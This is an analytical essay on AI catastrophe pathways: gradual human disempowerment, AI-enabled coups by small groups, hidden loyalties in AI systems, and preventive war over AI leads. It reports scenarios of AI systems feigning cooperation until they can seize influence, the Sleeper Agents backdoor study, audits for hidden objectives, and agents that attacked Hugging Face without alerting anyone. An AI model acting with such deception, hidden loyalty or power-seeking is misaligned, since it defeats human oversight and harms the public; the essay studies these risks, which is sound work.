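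If Barnett is right, AI rule over most of the universe need not be a tragedy, provided the people on Earth are well treated. The disagreement is about whether the AIs' civilisation would contain anything of value. Galaxies full of minds that enjoyed their lives would support his view, but if they were full of machines computing digits of pi, with nobody to care about the result, they would support it only for someone who thinks that satisfying a machine's goal is good in itself.

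Barnett's reply does not address the objection that an AI could dominate people without mistreating them. According to the philosopher Philip Pettit, whose work Bales draws on, one person can dominate another without ever interfering, because the ability to interfere is enough. People who lived comfortably only because an AI permitted it would therefore be dominated from the first day. Most people today have little influence over their own governments and none over other galaxies, so some would hardly notice the change, and the subjects of a cruel dictator might welcome it. But citizens can sometimes remove a government, and dictators eventually die. If a locked-in AI began to treat people badly, they would have no remedy. The stability that made their political position hopeless would also protect them from a change in the AI's goals, so people who depended on a kind ruler might have reason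 to hope that the lock-in held.

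## How people could lose control without a takeover

People could also end up comfortable and powerless without any AI trying to rule them. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) describes how this could happen without a sudden leap in AI capability. Companies, governments and families hand one task after another to AI because it does the task better or more cheaply. Each decision makes sense to whoever makes it, but together they could leave humanity with no real influence over its future.

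The argument starts from the claim that institutions serve people partly because of laws and elections, and partly because they depend on people. Companies need workers and customers, and governments need taxpayers, soldiers and officials. This gives people bargaining power even where their formal rights are weak. A general strike can bring down a government that ignores elections, but it would have little effect if machines did the work.

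Earlier machines also took over work, but people could move to jobs the machines couldn't do. Kulveit and colleagues are concerned with AI that eventually outperforms people at nearly every kind of work and thought, leaving them no other jobs to move to. The handover is gradual, but the model still depends on AI becoming extremely capable. Someone who doubts that it will can reject this model too.

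### How the economy, culture and the state depend on people

People earn money by working and influence what companies produce by spending it. The International Labour Organization estimated in 2024 that about 52% of the world's income went to workers. If that share fell towards zero, companies would increasingly produce what other companies and a few owners wanted. A firm that makes cooling equipment for automated data centres, for example, sells to other companies rather than to households. People would lose influence over production even if nobody stopped them from buying things, because their spending would make up less and less of what companies earn.

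Culture depends on people to pass it on, so a custom that ruins everyone who adopts it usually runs out of followers. This check has never been strong, as the long history of smoking shows, but it would weaken further if AI systems wrote most of the news and fiction and also kept people company. An idea could then spread because it held people's attention, or because AI systems kept repeating it to one another, even if it harmed the people who believed it.

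The state depends on people for money and obedience. Police officers can refuse to fire on a crowd, and clerks can leak documents or deliberately work slowly. A government with automated police and offices would not face this resistance. Officials might buy these systems only to save money and find out later that they had also removed a limit on what their successors could do.

The losses reinforce one another. Suppose automated companies pay most of a country's taxes, and legislators listen to them and relax the rules on AI in schools and broadcasting. People then learn about the economy mainly from AI that those companies run, so fewer of them want to tax or restrict the companies. The companies grow and pay an even larger share of taxes. For this reason, Kulveit and colleagues doubt that people can rely on one social system to repair another. The state can support workers who lose their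 wages, for example, but they then depend entirely on a state that no longer needs them.

*Memetic Capture* (2026) argues that this spiral begins with culture, because people use the values they get from culture to govern the economy and the state. It also claims that recommendation algorithms have already radicalised politics and shifted election results, but the evidence for that is mixed. During the 2020 American election, Andrew Guess and colleagues gave thousands of Facebook and Instagram users a feed sorted by time instead of by an algorithm. After three months, they found no clear change in how polarised those users were. A short experiment can't rule out a slow effect on a whole society, but the spiral's supposed starting point is far from established.

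*Policy myopia as a mechanism of gradual disempowerment in Post-AGI governance* (2026) describes where the spiral could end. Elections still take place, but representatives only ratify what AI systems recommend. Although opposition is still allowed, citizens can't follow the systems' reasoning well enough to know what to oppose.

### A state that lives on automated companies

A government might collect $100 billion a year, with $80 billion from taxes on people's work and spending and $20 billion from companies. If people protest against bad treatment by stopping a quarter of their work and spending, it loses $20 billion. Once AI does most of the work, the government might collect $10 billion from people and $90 billion from automated companies. The same protest would then cost it $2.5 billion, while the companies could cost it $4.5 billion by moving 5% of their business abroad. Its ministers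 may be no worse than before, but they would have more reason to fear upsetting a few companies than a quarter of the public.

Some countries already live largely on income that their citizens don't produce. Political scientists call them rentier states, and *Position* (2026), which argues for a tax on AI use, gives Venezuela, Saudi Arabia and Oman as examples. Their governments have drawn most of their income from oil, so they have depended less on a productive and cooperative population.

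There is some evidence that this makes governments less accountable. In *Does Oil Hinder Democracy?* (2001), the political scientist Michael Ross studied 113 countries and found that those more dependent on oil tended to be less democratic. But many of them had been undemocratic before anyone found oil. In *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?* (2011), Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo followed countries over much longer periods and found no sign that oil made them less democratic. Norway, for example, was a stable democracy when it found oil in 1969 and has remained one.

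The comparison with oil states also doesn't show that people become poor when a state stops needing their taxes. Saudi citizens pay no personal income tax and get free schooling and health care. In 2011, as revolts spread through the Arab world, the Saudi king announced about $130 billion of new spending on housing, wages and benefits. He didn't need his subjects' money, but he did need them not to revolt, and he needed human soldiers and police in case they did. A state with automated forces would have less reason to spend money on its citizens, so in that respect oil states are a milder case than the one Kulveit and colleagues have in mind.

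Automated companies also differ from oilfields in that they could lobby ministers, threaten to leave, and supply the advice on which the government bases its decisions.

The Gulf states are also evidence against the model, because foreign workers do most of the private-sector work there and can't vote. Slaves and serfs did essential work for centuries and had hardly any political power. Being needed is therefore not enough to give people influence, and anyone using the model has to explain why it would decide how much influence citizens have when they also have votes, courts and property.

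### Christiano, Critch and Kasirzadeh

Christiano told an early version of this story in *What failure looks like* (2019). In its first half, which he called "going out with a whimper", machine learning becomes far better at reaching goals that people can easily measure than at giving them what they want. A police force can reduce reported crime by preventing crimes or by discouraging people from reporting them, and a system that learns by trial and error will do whichever works better. Investors own shares in increasingly profitable companies, while their advisers manipulate them into thinking they are having an effect on the world. People do get richer for a while, so they may never all agree that something has gone wrong.

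In the second half, some AI systems seek influence for themselves. They behave well as long as that gains them influence. When a war, a natural disaster or a cyberattack leaves society too weak to recover from many automated systems failing at once, these systems stop cooperating. This ending is much closer to a takeover and depends on the arguments about why an AI would seek power, while the "whimper" requires only systems that are very good at optimizing for the wrong target.

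In a 2021 interview on AXRP, a podcast about AI safety research, Christiano explained why people might be unable to reverse the handover. He compared it to delegating all the world's work to 100 billion new employees. People would then have no other way to get the work done, and the employees would not want to go back and could stop anyone who tried.

*What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* (2021), by the AI researcher Andrew Critch, describes a scenario with no villain. Companies adopt software to manage their staff, and later replace the staff, because those that don't fall behind. The automated companies trade mostly with each other, faster than regulators can follow. They also sell people excellent goods at very low prices, so it is hard to show a court that they have harmed anyone. By the time people realise that the companies' objectives conflict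 with human survival, they depend on the companies too much to shut them down.

Critch told several versions of the story, all with the same ending. Companies automate managers first in one version and engineers first in another, and in a third the banks adapt and become automated too. He compared the process to friends walking to a restaurant. If one gets distracted, the others keep going and the straggler catches up. Similarly, correcting one company's AI would achieve little if competition kept pushing every company in the same direction.

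*Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (Kasirzadeh, 2024) distinguishes "decisive" risks from "accumulative" ones. A decisive catastrophe is one abrupt event, such as a superintelligence seizing control. An accumulative one builds up through smaller disruptions that weaken society until some trigger causes an irreversible collapse. The paper's example, set in 2040, combines problems that might each be manageable alone: automation has eliminated nearly 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025, fake content has made rational public debate almost impossible, and networks of hijacked household devices attack power grids.

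In Kasirzadeh's account, society collapses because its systems break down, whereas in *Gradual Disempowerment* those systems may work extremely well for somebody else's benefit. The two accounts therefore need different evidence. Worsening blackouts and bank failures would support Kasirzadeh's account but would not suggest that people were becoming unnecessary.

### From lost influence to death

At the end of Critch's story, the companies use up or destroy farmland, drinking water and even oxygen, until humans can no longer survive. He covers this step in one sentence. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) presents a similar route as a flowchart, in which AI displaces workers until they can't afford what they need to survive. The flowchart doesn't explain why nobody would feed them.

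People can starve while food is for sale. In *Poverty and Famines* (1981), the economist Amartya Sen argued that Bengal had not much less food in 1943 than in earlier years, and that many of the roughly three million people who died in that year's famine starved because food prices had risen far beyond their wages. Historians still dispute how far the supply had fallen. Sen also observed that no functioning democracy with a free press had ever had a major famine, which suggests that losing political influence could make such a disaster more likely.

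Kulveit and colleagues think AI-run businesses could outbid people for land and energy. At recent prices, an average hectare of wheat brings in about $800 a year before costs, while a hectare of solar panels could produce perhaps $35,000 worth of electricity. Farmers still grow wheat because panels are expensive and the world can get the electricity it wants from a small fraction of its land. Farmland would lose that protection if automated industry could use almost unlimited power.

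Even people who own part of the automated economy could fall behind. Suppose a company reinvests 99% of its income, while a family reinvests a share s and lives on the rest. If both earn the same return, then by the time the company has grown 10,000-fold, the family's wealth has grown by a factor of

10,000^(s/0.99)

| Share the family reinvests | Growth of the family's wealth | Wealth relative to the company's, compared with the start |
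|---|---|---|
| 95% | 6,900-fold | 69% |
| 80% | 1,700-fold | 17% |
| 50% | 105-fold | 1% |
| 0% | none | 0.01% |

A family that reinvests half its income becomes about a hundred times richer, but its share of the economy falls to about 1% of what it was. It loses influence without becoming poor. However, if the price of land rose as fast as the company's wealth, the family could afford only about a hundredth as much land as before. Most people would start with much less to invest. The *World Inequality Report 2022* estimated that the poorer half of humanity owned about 2% of the world's wealth.

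Still, farm owners who refused to sell would not starve just because others could outbid them for land. They would first have to lose their farms through taxes, debt, new laws or force. Everyone with wealth would also have to let the rest starve. Giving each of 8.3 billion people $10 a day would cost about $30 trillion a year, or a quarter of the world's present output. In an economy a hundred times larger, the same sum would be a quarter of one percent of output, though it would buy less food if food prices had risen too.

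For people to lose influence, institutions only have to stop depending on them. For mass death, everyone in charge, human or AI, would also have to be unwilling or unable to give up a small share of what they have to keep people alive. That depends partly on the disputed question of whether an AI would care even slightly about people. Neither *Gradual Disempowerment* nor Critch's story settles that question, so both make a much weaker case for mass death than for lost influence. The deaths would also have to come quickly to count as mass death, as they might if food prices suddenly jumped.

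### What could keep people in control

Voters could tax automated companies and share out the money, or give every citizen shares in them. *Position* recommends introducing such taxes early, before governments lose their reason to care about citizens. But a later government could repeal the taxes once it no longer needed the people they protect. Shares might last longer than benefits because they make people owners instead of claimants, but owners still need courts to uphold their rights.

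Pensioners are the best evidence that people can keep influence for a long time without being economically useful. They do little paid work, yet rich democracies spend enormous sums on them, partly because they vote in large numbers. However, pensioners have working children, and the officials who run the system expect to grow old themselves. An automated ministry would have no such officials. The example therefore doesn't show that a whole population could keep its influence without being economically useful.

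AI itself might help people keep control. A system that faithfully served its user could point out a misleading news report, or warn that a convenient new law would leave voters with less say. But honest advice to each person can still leave everyone worse off. Suppose two rival companies each earn $100 million while people run them. If only one automates its management, it earns $130 million and the other earns $60 million. If both automate, each earns $90 million, and people lose control of both. An honest adviser would tell either owner to automate, whatever the rival does. It would also tell them that both would do better with a binding agreement not to automate, and it could help them write one and check that both sides kept it.

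It is unclear whether people could reach such agreements in time. So far they have avoided nuclear war, in which the destruction would be sudden and obvious to both sides. They have done much worse at limiting climate change, where the damage builds up slowly and each country gains by leaving the effort to others. A gradual loss of influence looks more like climate change. In one of Critch's versions, countries with loose rules attract the automated companies and boom, and stricter countries then relax theirs or fall behind.

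Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that both Kulveit and colleagues and Kasirzadeh include only feedback that makes matters worse. In their accounts, society slides towards catastrophe without serious opposition. He points out that people react to what they expect as well as to what has happened. If enough customers believe a bank will fail, they withdraw their money and it does fail. The expectation of powerful AI could likewise produce strikes, bans and new political parties before the AI arrives. He calls such a break a "social singularity". Local campaigns against data centres are a small example.

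This is a gap in *Gradual Disempowerment*, but less so in the earlier stories. Christiano expected popular movements for reform, but thought they would mostly aim at the wrong things. In Critch's story, people appeal to their governments, which find that they could shut the companies down only by fighting a civil war. These writers therefore disagree with Jedlička mainly about whether resistance would come early enough, while people could still refuse to do work that others needed. His view is not very reassuring either, since he expects that the spread of AI could bring major social conflict.

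### Slow adoption and delegated work

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, expect people to remain in control for a different reason. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they compare AI to electricity, which took decades to transform factories because owners first had to redesign their buildings and reorganise the work. They expect AI to spread slowly too, especially where mistakes are dangerous. They think that as machines take over tasks, more and more jobs will consist of telling AI what to do and checking the results. Companies would want to keep that control because unreliable systems lose them money.

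Slow adoption would give people more time to notice a problem, but it doesn't rule out a gradual loss of control. The prediction about supervision is a better answer, because if checking AI remains valuable human work, people will still be needed and will keep their bargaining power. That would change if AI became better than people at supervising AI. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) predicts that people will compete with teams of humans and AI assistants before they compete with AI working alone. Narayanan and Kapoor might expect such teams to last, while Kulveit and colleagues would see them as a step towards replacing people.

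Data on delegation don't yet show who is right. Anthropic's rapid automation of its own research is evidence against slow adoption, but it is weak evidence about hospitals or tax offices because an AI company has the skills, tools and motive to automate its own work.

Anthropic's Economic Index of September 2025 found that among businesses that had built the company's models into their own software, 77% of uses were automation, in which the model does the task with little discussion. The figure was about half in Anthropic's ordinary chat service, where the share of conversations in which people handed over a whole task had risen from 27% to 39% in about eight months.

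These figures are a year old and cover one company's customers. Businesses that connect a model to their software usually do so to automate something, so a high share is unsurprising. The index also counts every use equally, whether it is drafting a reminder or refusing a loan, and it doesn't show whether anyone checked the result.

People can also delegate a task without losing control of it. *Who's in Charge?* argues that deferring to an AI isn't harmful to individual users in itself, and disempowers them only if it distorts, for example, their picture of reality or their own values. For institutions, Sienicki and Sienicki ask whether people still have effective decision rights and something to replace the AI with. A bank or a ministry could test this by switching its AI off for a week to see whether its staff could still do the work.

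## Rule by a few people with AI

An AI that reliably obeyed its owner would not try to take over, but could help its owner do so. Daniel Kokotajlo, who co-wrote *AI 2027*, warned about this on 8 September 2026 (CBS News, *Humans are "close to being outsmarted" by superintelligence, AI expert says*). He doubted that AI companies could control superintelligence, but wrote that if they did, it would obey "the commands and values of a tiny handful of people", and power would be more concentrated than ever before.

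In this threat model the AI works as intended, so engineers would find no fault to correct. Sienicki and Sienicki accept that AI can shift power between people without acting independently, but argue that concentrated power is not in itself a catastrophe. Anyone who predicts a catastrophe has to explain how the powerful would come to do harm and why nobody could stop them. The usual explanation is that AI would replace the people who can stop them now.

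### The people a ruler needs

In March 1920, right-wing troops occupied Berlin, and the politician Wolfgang Kapp declared himself chancellor of Germany. Workers went on strike, senior officials ignored his orders, and the central bank refused to give him money. He gave up after four days. In December 2024, South Korea's president declared martial law and sent soldiers to parliament. Many moved slowly or avoided using force, and lawmakers got in and voted to end martial law. The president backed down after about six hours. The Constitutional Court later credited this outcome to both the protesters and the half-hearted conduct of the soldiers and police.

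If a coup needs the help of 12 commanders and each independently has a 90% chance of agreeing, the chance that all 12 agree is 28%. If AI reduced the number of commanders needed to three, the chance would be 73%. Real commanders don't decide independently, however. In *Seizing Power* (2014), the political scientist Naunihal Singh argues that soldiers mostly join the side they expect to win, so a plotter who looks likely to win can gain everyone's help at once. Jonathan Powell and Clayton Thyne counted 457 coup attempts between 1950 and 2010, about half of which succeeded.

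Dictators' need for other people's help is an unreliable check on their power, because they have often secured that help by paying the few people they need most and frightening the rest. But they have always needed people, and AI that could do the work of soldiers, officials and workers would end that need.

The summary of the 80,000 Hours podcast episode *How AI-enabled coups could allow a tiny group to seize power* claims that democracies came to dominate after the Industrial Revolution because countries needed educated citizens to use new technology, and that advanced AI would reverse this. But the need for skilled workers was at most one cause of democracy, since Nazi Germany and the Soviet Union needed them too.

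### Three risk factors

In *AI-enabled coups* (2025), Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argue that AI more capable than people could let a very small group, or even one person, seize power in an established democracy. They identify three risk factors.

One way a few people could come to rule is through an AI workforce loyal to a single leader. Human officials are usually loyal to the law, their colleagues and their families as well as to their boss. A leader who replaced them with AI systems that answered only to him would no longer need their support. The AI would have to be good enough to do their jobs, but it wouldn't need to be superintelligent. Replacing soldiers and police would also take capable robots.

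An AI with a hidden loyalty appears to serve an institution but secretly serves someone else. An army might buy a system that passes every test but later obeys its developer instead of the army's generals. In *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Evan Hubinger and colleagues produced something similar on a small scale. They trained models to write safe code when told that the year was 2023 and to insert security flaws when told that it was 2024. Standard safety training did not remove this behaviour, but a rule that reacts to a date is much simpler than lasting loyalty to a person.

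Inspectors can sometimes find hidden objectives in a model. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Samuel Marks and colleagues gave four teams a model they had trained to have one. Three teams found it, but the fourth, which could question the model but not examine its internal workings or training data, failed. An audit's success therefore depends heavily on how much access the company gives the auditors.

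The last risk factor is exclusive access to the strongest systems. If a few people can use AI that is far better than anyone else's at strategy, hacking or weapons design, their opponents may not know what they are facing. Companies already use models that outsiders can't. For example, most of the agents that attacked Hugging Face were copies of an internal model that OpenAI did not plan to release.

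These factors would help different groups in different ways.

| Group | What it has already | Risk factors that would help it most | What it lacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| A head of government | Legal authority over the army, police and civil service | A loyal AI workforce | The ability to build the AI itself |
| A military faction | Weapons and a chain of command | A loyal AI workforce, or hidden loyalties in military systems | Officials who will run the country |
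| The leadership of an AI company | The best AI, before anyone else has it | Exclusive access and hidden loyalties | Soldiers, police and legal authority |

A head of government could act gradually and perhaps legally, by replacing officials with AI as they retired. No single replacement would look like a coup. A military faction would have to move more suddenly, but AI could do the work of government for it. Kapp failed because he had troops in the capital but nobody to do that work.

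The company route is the least familiar. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025), a study of how companies use AI internally, describes a scenario in which an executive and a few trusted researchers have unrestricted access to their company's next system and begin to use it for their own ends. They would still need a way to turn the system's good advice and hacking skill into control over a country. They might get it if the government came to depend on their systems, or if they allied with a president who had the army but not the AI, since each side would then supply what the other most lacked.

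### What has to be true

The threat model assumes that somebody can make AI loyal to a person or a small group, that this person or group has much better AI than their opponents, and that the checks on them are weak.

Under the first assumption, AI alignment, the effort to make AI pursue the goals people intend, could prevent an AI takeover but still let a few people seize power. If engineers learned to make a superintelligence do exactly what its operator wanted, it would have no goal of its own that required taking power from people, so the AI takeover described earlier would no longer be a danger. But the operator could still order it to take power from everyone else, and better alignment would make it more reliable in carrying out that order.

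Developers could instead align an AI to the law, so that it refuses to help anyone seize power illegally. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar want AI developers to set and enforce rules like this. Such an AI would restore some of the protection that reluctant soldiers and officials now provide. But it would protect people only if no single leader could retrain it, and it would be of little use against a leader who changed the law first.

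The two kinds of takeover could also happen together. In the discussion of *AI-enabled coups*, one participant argued that a person attempting a coup would make it very easy for misaligned AI to seize power for itself, because the plotter would have to trust the AI and could hardly use other people to keep it in check. If the AI handed power back, that would be evidence that alignment had worked. The plotter could not be sure in advance that it would, and so has a selfish reason not to try.

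The second assumption, a large lead, is more plausible if AI progress accelerates. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) points out that when growth keeps speeding up, a small early lead becomes proportionally larger, even if everyone follows the same path. Suppose the first doubling in capability takes 12 months, each later doubling takes half as long as the one before, and a rival follows exactly a year behind. After 21 months, the leader has doubled its capability three times, while the rival has not completed its first doubling.

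| Months since the leader started | Leader's capability | Rival's capability | Leader's advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 2 | 1 | 2 times |
| 18 | 4 | 1.33 | 3 times |
| 21 | 8 | 1.6 | 5 times |
| 22.5 | 16 | 1.78 | 9 times |

If every doubling took a year, the advantage would stay at 2. The example depends on the acceleration continuing, and the software loop may slow down long before this. It also measures capability rather than power, since a company whose AI was nine times better than its rivals' would still have no police force.

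### Would such rulers kill?

A few people with obedient AI could subjugate a country without killing many of its inhabitants. They could not easily cause mass death within one country, because the term here means the death of at least a tenth of humanity. The United States has about 4% of the world's population. Only India and China have enough people, and either would have to lose nearly 60% of them. Mass death would therefore require control over much of the world, or a disaster that crossed borders.

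The death of 830 million people in five years would also have no precedent among government killings. In *Death by Government* (1994), the political scientist R. J. Rummel estimated that governments killed about 169 million people outside combat between 1900 and 1987, a figure other scholars consider too high. The five years would average 166 million deaths each, almost as many as Rummel estimated for all 88 years.

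Rummel concluded that the more unchecked power a government has, the more people it is likely to kill. On his view, AI that removed the remaining checks would be extremely dangerous. But most dictatorships don't commit mass killings, so other researchers have studied what distinguishes those that do. Barbara Harff's *No Lessons Learned from the Holocaust?* (2003) examined 126 internal wars and collapses of government between 1955 and 1997, of which 35 led to genocide or the mass murder of political opponents. Autocratic rule made such killing more likely, as did severe political upheaval, earlier mass killings, and leaders whose ideology excluded whole groups of people. A model with six such factors correctly classified 74% of the cases by whether they led to mass killing.

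Fear of losing seems to matter as well. Benjamin Valentino, Paul Huth and Dylan Balch-Lindsay (2004) examined 147 wars in *Draining the Sea* and found that governments were more likely to kill civilians on a large scale when fighting guerrillas, especially if the guerrillas had strong popular support or seriously threatened the government. Because guerrillas are hard to find among the people who feed and hide them, some governments attack those people instead.

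This research gives some reason for hope. A ruler whose AI could find every rebel would have less reason to destroy villages, and one whom nobody could overthrow would have less to fear from the public. He could also keep people alive with a tiny share of a large automated economy's output. A human ruler is also more likely than a misaligned AI to care at least a little whether other people live. Most people do, although those who seize power by force may not be typical.

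But the ruler would be this secure only after he had won. Before that, he might already have automated forces that would fire on anyone, while still facing a large, frightened opposition. That combination looks more dangerous than either a weak government or one that nobody could challenge.

Some mass killings have no strategic purpose. Europe's Jews posed no military threat to Nazi Germany. The Khmer Rouge, who ruled Cambodia from 1975 to 1979, depended on people to work the fields, yet between 1.5 and 2 million of the country's roughly 8 million people died under them. The regime's need for workers did not save these people, so AI that replaces workers might increase the danger less than it seems. Vietnam's army ended the Khmer Rouge's rule, but an army might not be able to defeat a ruler with similar beliefs and an obedient AI, so the killing could continue for longer.

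People might also die because the ruler did not care enough to help them. Stephan Haggard and Marcus Noland's *Famine in North Korea* (2007) estimates that between 600,000 and 1 million people, or 3 to 5% of the population, died in the famine of the 1990s. The government put the army and the elite first, and it stayed in power. An automated state would have even less need to feed people, but it would probably be much richer than North Korea, so it would save very little by letting them starve.

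Losing human soldiers who could refuse to kill may also matter less than one would expect. In *Ordinary Men* (1992), the historian Christopher Browning studied a German police battalion in occupied Poland. Before its first massacre, the commander offered to excuse anyone who felt unable to take part. About a dozen of nearly 500 men accepted at once, and more dropped out during the shooting. The battalion went on to shoot at least 38,000 Jews. Soldiers' reluctance has done more to stop governments from crushing large peaceful protests than from murdering isolated minorities. Removing that reluctance would therefore help a ruler take and keep power more than it would help him kill.

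On this evidence, rule by a few people with AI is much more likely to mean subjugation than mass death. But people's survival would not be guaranteed, because it would depend on what the rulers, and later their successors, wanted.

### Rivals, whistleblowers and open models

Competitors might stop a small group from winning. The economist Kaushik Basu gives a historical parallel in *Is an AI-pocalypse inevitable?*, noting that atomic bombs have been used in only one war, when the United States had a monopoly on them, and that restraint took hold after other countries got the bomb. But the United States kept its monopoly for four more years without using the bomb again, which weakens the example.

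Competition would protect people better against a company than against their own government. Rival AI companies a month or two behind the leader could expose its plans or defend the state against it. A government's foreign rivals, however, may not want to free its citizens. The Soviet Union and the United States kept each other in check for 40 years, but this did not give Soviet citizens a vote. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar recommend that governments buy AI for critical systems from several independent suppliers, so that a hidden loyalty in one supplier's AI could not compromise every system. But a president who controlled all the suppliers could make all their AI loyal to himself.

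Whistleblowers are another obstacle. Employees of AI companies have spoken out before, as Jacob Coxon did when he left Anthropic. But they can report only what they know about, and *AI Behind Closed Doors* predicts that an AI-enabled coup would need far fewer conspirators than an ordinary one. As AI takes over more of a company's research, fewer people will be able to notice anything wrong. AI systems could report wrongdoing themselves, but when several of the agents that attacked Hugging Face considered alerting a human, none did.

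Some people hope that open models, which anyone can download and run, will prevent a monopoly. Such models could help journalists to investigate a government and small companies to defend their computers. However, the owners of the largest data centres would keep an advantage, because they might run ten million copies of a model while someone else could run only a thousand. A model that helps citizens resist a tyrant might also help somebody make a biological weapon. Sienicki and Sienicki consider neither concentration nor diffusion automatically safe, and note that wide diffusion raises the question of whether anyone can monitor and govern powerful AI effectively.

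Chanda Prescod-Weinstein, a physicist at the University of New Hampshire, sees no risk of superintelligence and considers "technofascists" the real threat, Common Dreams reported in late November 2026. The same article argues that existing AI systems can already expand the power of governments and companies through mass surveillance and manipulation. That seems right, and it means people who expect AI progress to stall should still take concentrated power seriously. But a government that uses today's AI to identify its critics still needs police officers to arrest them, and it would need much more capable machines to do without human help entirely.

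### Checks on AI power in 2026

American checks on AI companies grew in 2026, but few deal with this danger directly. President Donald Trump and six companies agreed to a voluntary accord in September, according to Mascellino's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (2026). Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) lists the accord's four layers: controls on the models, an internal team to check the controls, an external auditor, and an independent board committee.

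The controls are mainly meant to stop models from hacking or helping with biological and chemical threats. None of the four layers limits what a company's leaders or the government may order an obedient AI to do. An external auditor might still find a hidden loyalty by accident, or notice that a few executives had unusual access. But according to Business Standard's *US AI accord*, the accord sets up no common government-appointed auditor and no single testing method. The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* reports that the companies later agreed to hire their auditors by 31 December 2026 and to aim for a first meeting of the board committees by 31 January 2027.

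Boards have a mixed record of restraining the people who run AI companies. OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman in November 2023 and took him back within five days, after nearly all the staff threatened to leave. The staff sided with him this time, but the episode shows that they had real power over the company, which they would lose if AI did their work. In November 2026, Jensen Huang resigned as head of the chipmaker Nvidia while its board was reportedly preparing to remove him. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that he was back 11 days later, after Trump had lobbied the board directly. Boards that give in to such pressure would be a poor safeguard against an alliance between a president and a company.

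State laws are binding but narrow. In July 2026, Illinois became the first state to require independent audits of the largest AI developers, according to Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026). The auditors will check compliance with the Illinois law, which is mostly about safety practices and incidents. The audits start in 2028, but Lifland and colleagues expect AI that could replace a company's whole research staff in 2027. The requirement covers developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI*. Fines reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, and even the larger fine is less than 0.6% of such a company's annual revenue.

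The law's protection for employees may be the part most relevant to a secret seizure of power. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* describes confidential channels for reporting safety concerns. These would help an employee who discovered a hidden loyalty, as long as companies still employed people who might discover one.

Federal law could weaken or strengthen these rules. The original version of the FRONTIER Act, a bill in Congress, would have stopped states from imposing new auditing, incident reporting and risk transparency duties on AI developers. Broadband Breakfast's *EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws* (2026) reports that one of the bill's sponsors now wants to preserve state laws that are more protective.

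The Super Intelligence Force, which Trump announced in October to coordinate federal AI policy, is a weak check on a president because four of his appointees lead it. Congress is better placed to restrain a president. The opposition Democrats won majorities in both chambers in the November elections, and Lau and colleagues report that incoming committee chairs have promised to investigate AI companies and their ties to the White House. These investigations could establish who may give orders to the most powerful models and whether anyone else would see those orders.

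## War over AI

War could cause mass death before anyone built a superintelligence. A government would only have to believe that a rival was about to gain lasting dominance and that its own chances were better if it fought now rather than later. Political scientists call this preventive war. Historians still argue over how much fear of Russia's growing strength drove Germany to war in 1914. Israel's motive was clearer in 1981, when it bombed a reactor that might have helped Iraq build nuclear weapons.

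*The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025) collects papers on the race to build artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can match people at a broad range of important work. In one of them, Karl Mueller of RAND considers how a state might attack a rival's AI projects, whether by firing missiles at data centres and power stations, corrupting the software or assassinating researchers. He adds that China might not want to attack even if it were losing the race, because it could let American companies do the hardest work and then make better use of the results.

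### Why states fight when a deal would be better

War destroys things that both sides want, so there is normally a deal that both would prefer to fighting. In *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995), the political scientist James Fearon asked why the two sides sometimes fail to reach one. *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?* (Goldstein, 2025) gives a simple example. Two sides dispute a pot of resources worth 1, each has a 50% chance of winning a war, and the war would destroy 20% of the pot. Fighting is worth 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.4 to each side, so both would be better off with any split between 40–60 and 60–40.

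More generally, let p be side A's chance of winning and d the share that war destroys. Both sides prefer peace if A's share x satisfies

p(1 − d) < x < 1 − (1 − p)(1 − d)

The gap between the two limits is always d, so a more destructive war leaves more room for a deal.

Private information can leave no deal that both sides prefer to war. If a war would leave 0.8 of the prize and each side believes it has a 70% chance of winning, each expects 0.7 × 0.8 = 0.56 from fighting, and no deal can give both of them that much. They can't easily correct the mistake by sharing what they know, because each has a reason to bluff and a secret weapon may stop working once the enemy knows about it. AI makes this problem worse because companies keep some of their strongest models to themselves, and nobody knows how to turn a test score into a chance of winning a war.

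States can also fight without any such mistake, if one of them cannot trust the other's promises. Suppose the pot is worth 1 in each of the next ten years. State A would have a 60% chance of winning a war today, but only a 10% chance from next year, when state B will have much better AI. War destroys 20% of every year's pot, and the winner keeps the rest.

If A attacks now, it can expect 10 × 0.6 × 0.8 = 4.8, and B can expect 3.2. An even split for ten years would give each of them 5. But once B is stronger, it will want a new deal, and it will never need to give A more than 0.28 a year to avoid a war. Even if B gave A the whole pot this year and 0.28 in each of the next nine years, A would get only 1 + 9 × 0.28 = 3.52. So A attacks, although both sides know that an even split would be better for them.

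Attacking can be A's better option even if A isn't sure that B's AI will work. Let q be the chance that it works, and suppose the even split continues if it doesn't. Peace is then worth 5 − 1.98q to A, so A does better by attacking once q is above about 10%. Leaders' beliefs about AI can therefore matter more than its actual capabilities. In *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, Burdette and Demelash ask whether the race makes war more likely. The newsletter Import AI sums up their answer as yes, if people believe in powerful AI.

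Real leaders seem much more reluctant to attack than this arithmetic suggests. The mathematician John von Neumann favoured a preventive attack on the Soviet Union around 1950. The American government decided against one, although it could see its nuclear lead disappearing.

### What nuclear weapons change

The example looks very different if the war would be more destructive. The table below assumes that the two sides split evenly this year and, in later years, share equally whatever they save by not fighting.

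| Share of the pot that war destroys | A's expected total if it attacks now | A's total under peace |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 4.8 | 2.1 |
| 50% | 3.0 | 3.2 |
| 90% | 0.6 | 4.6 |

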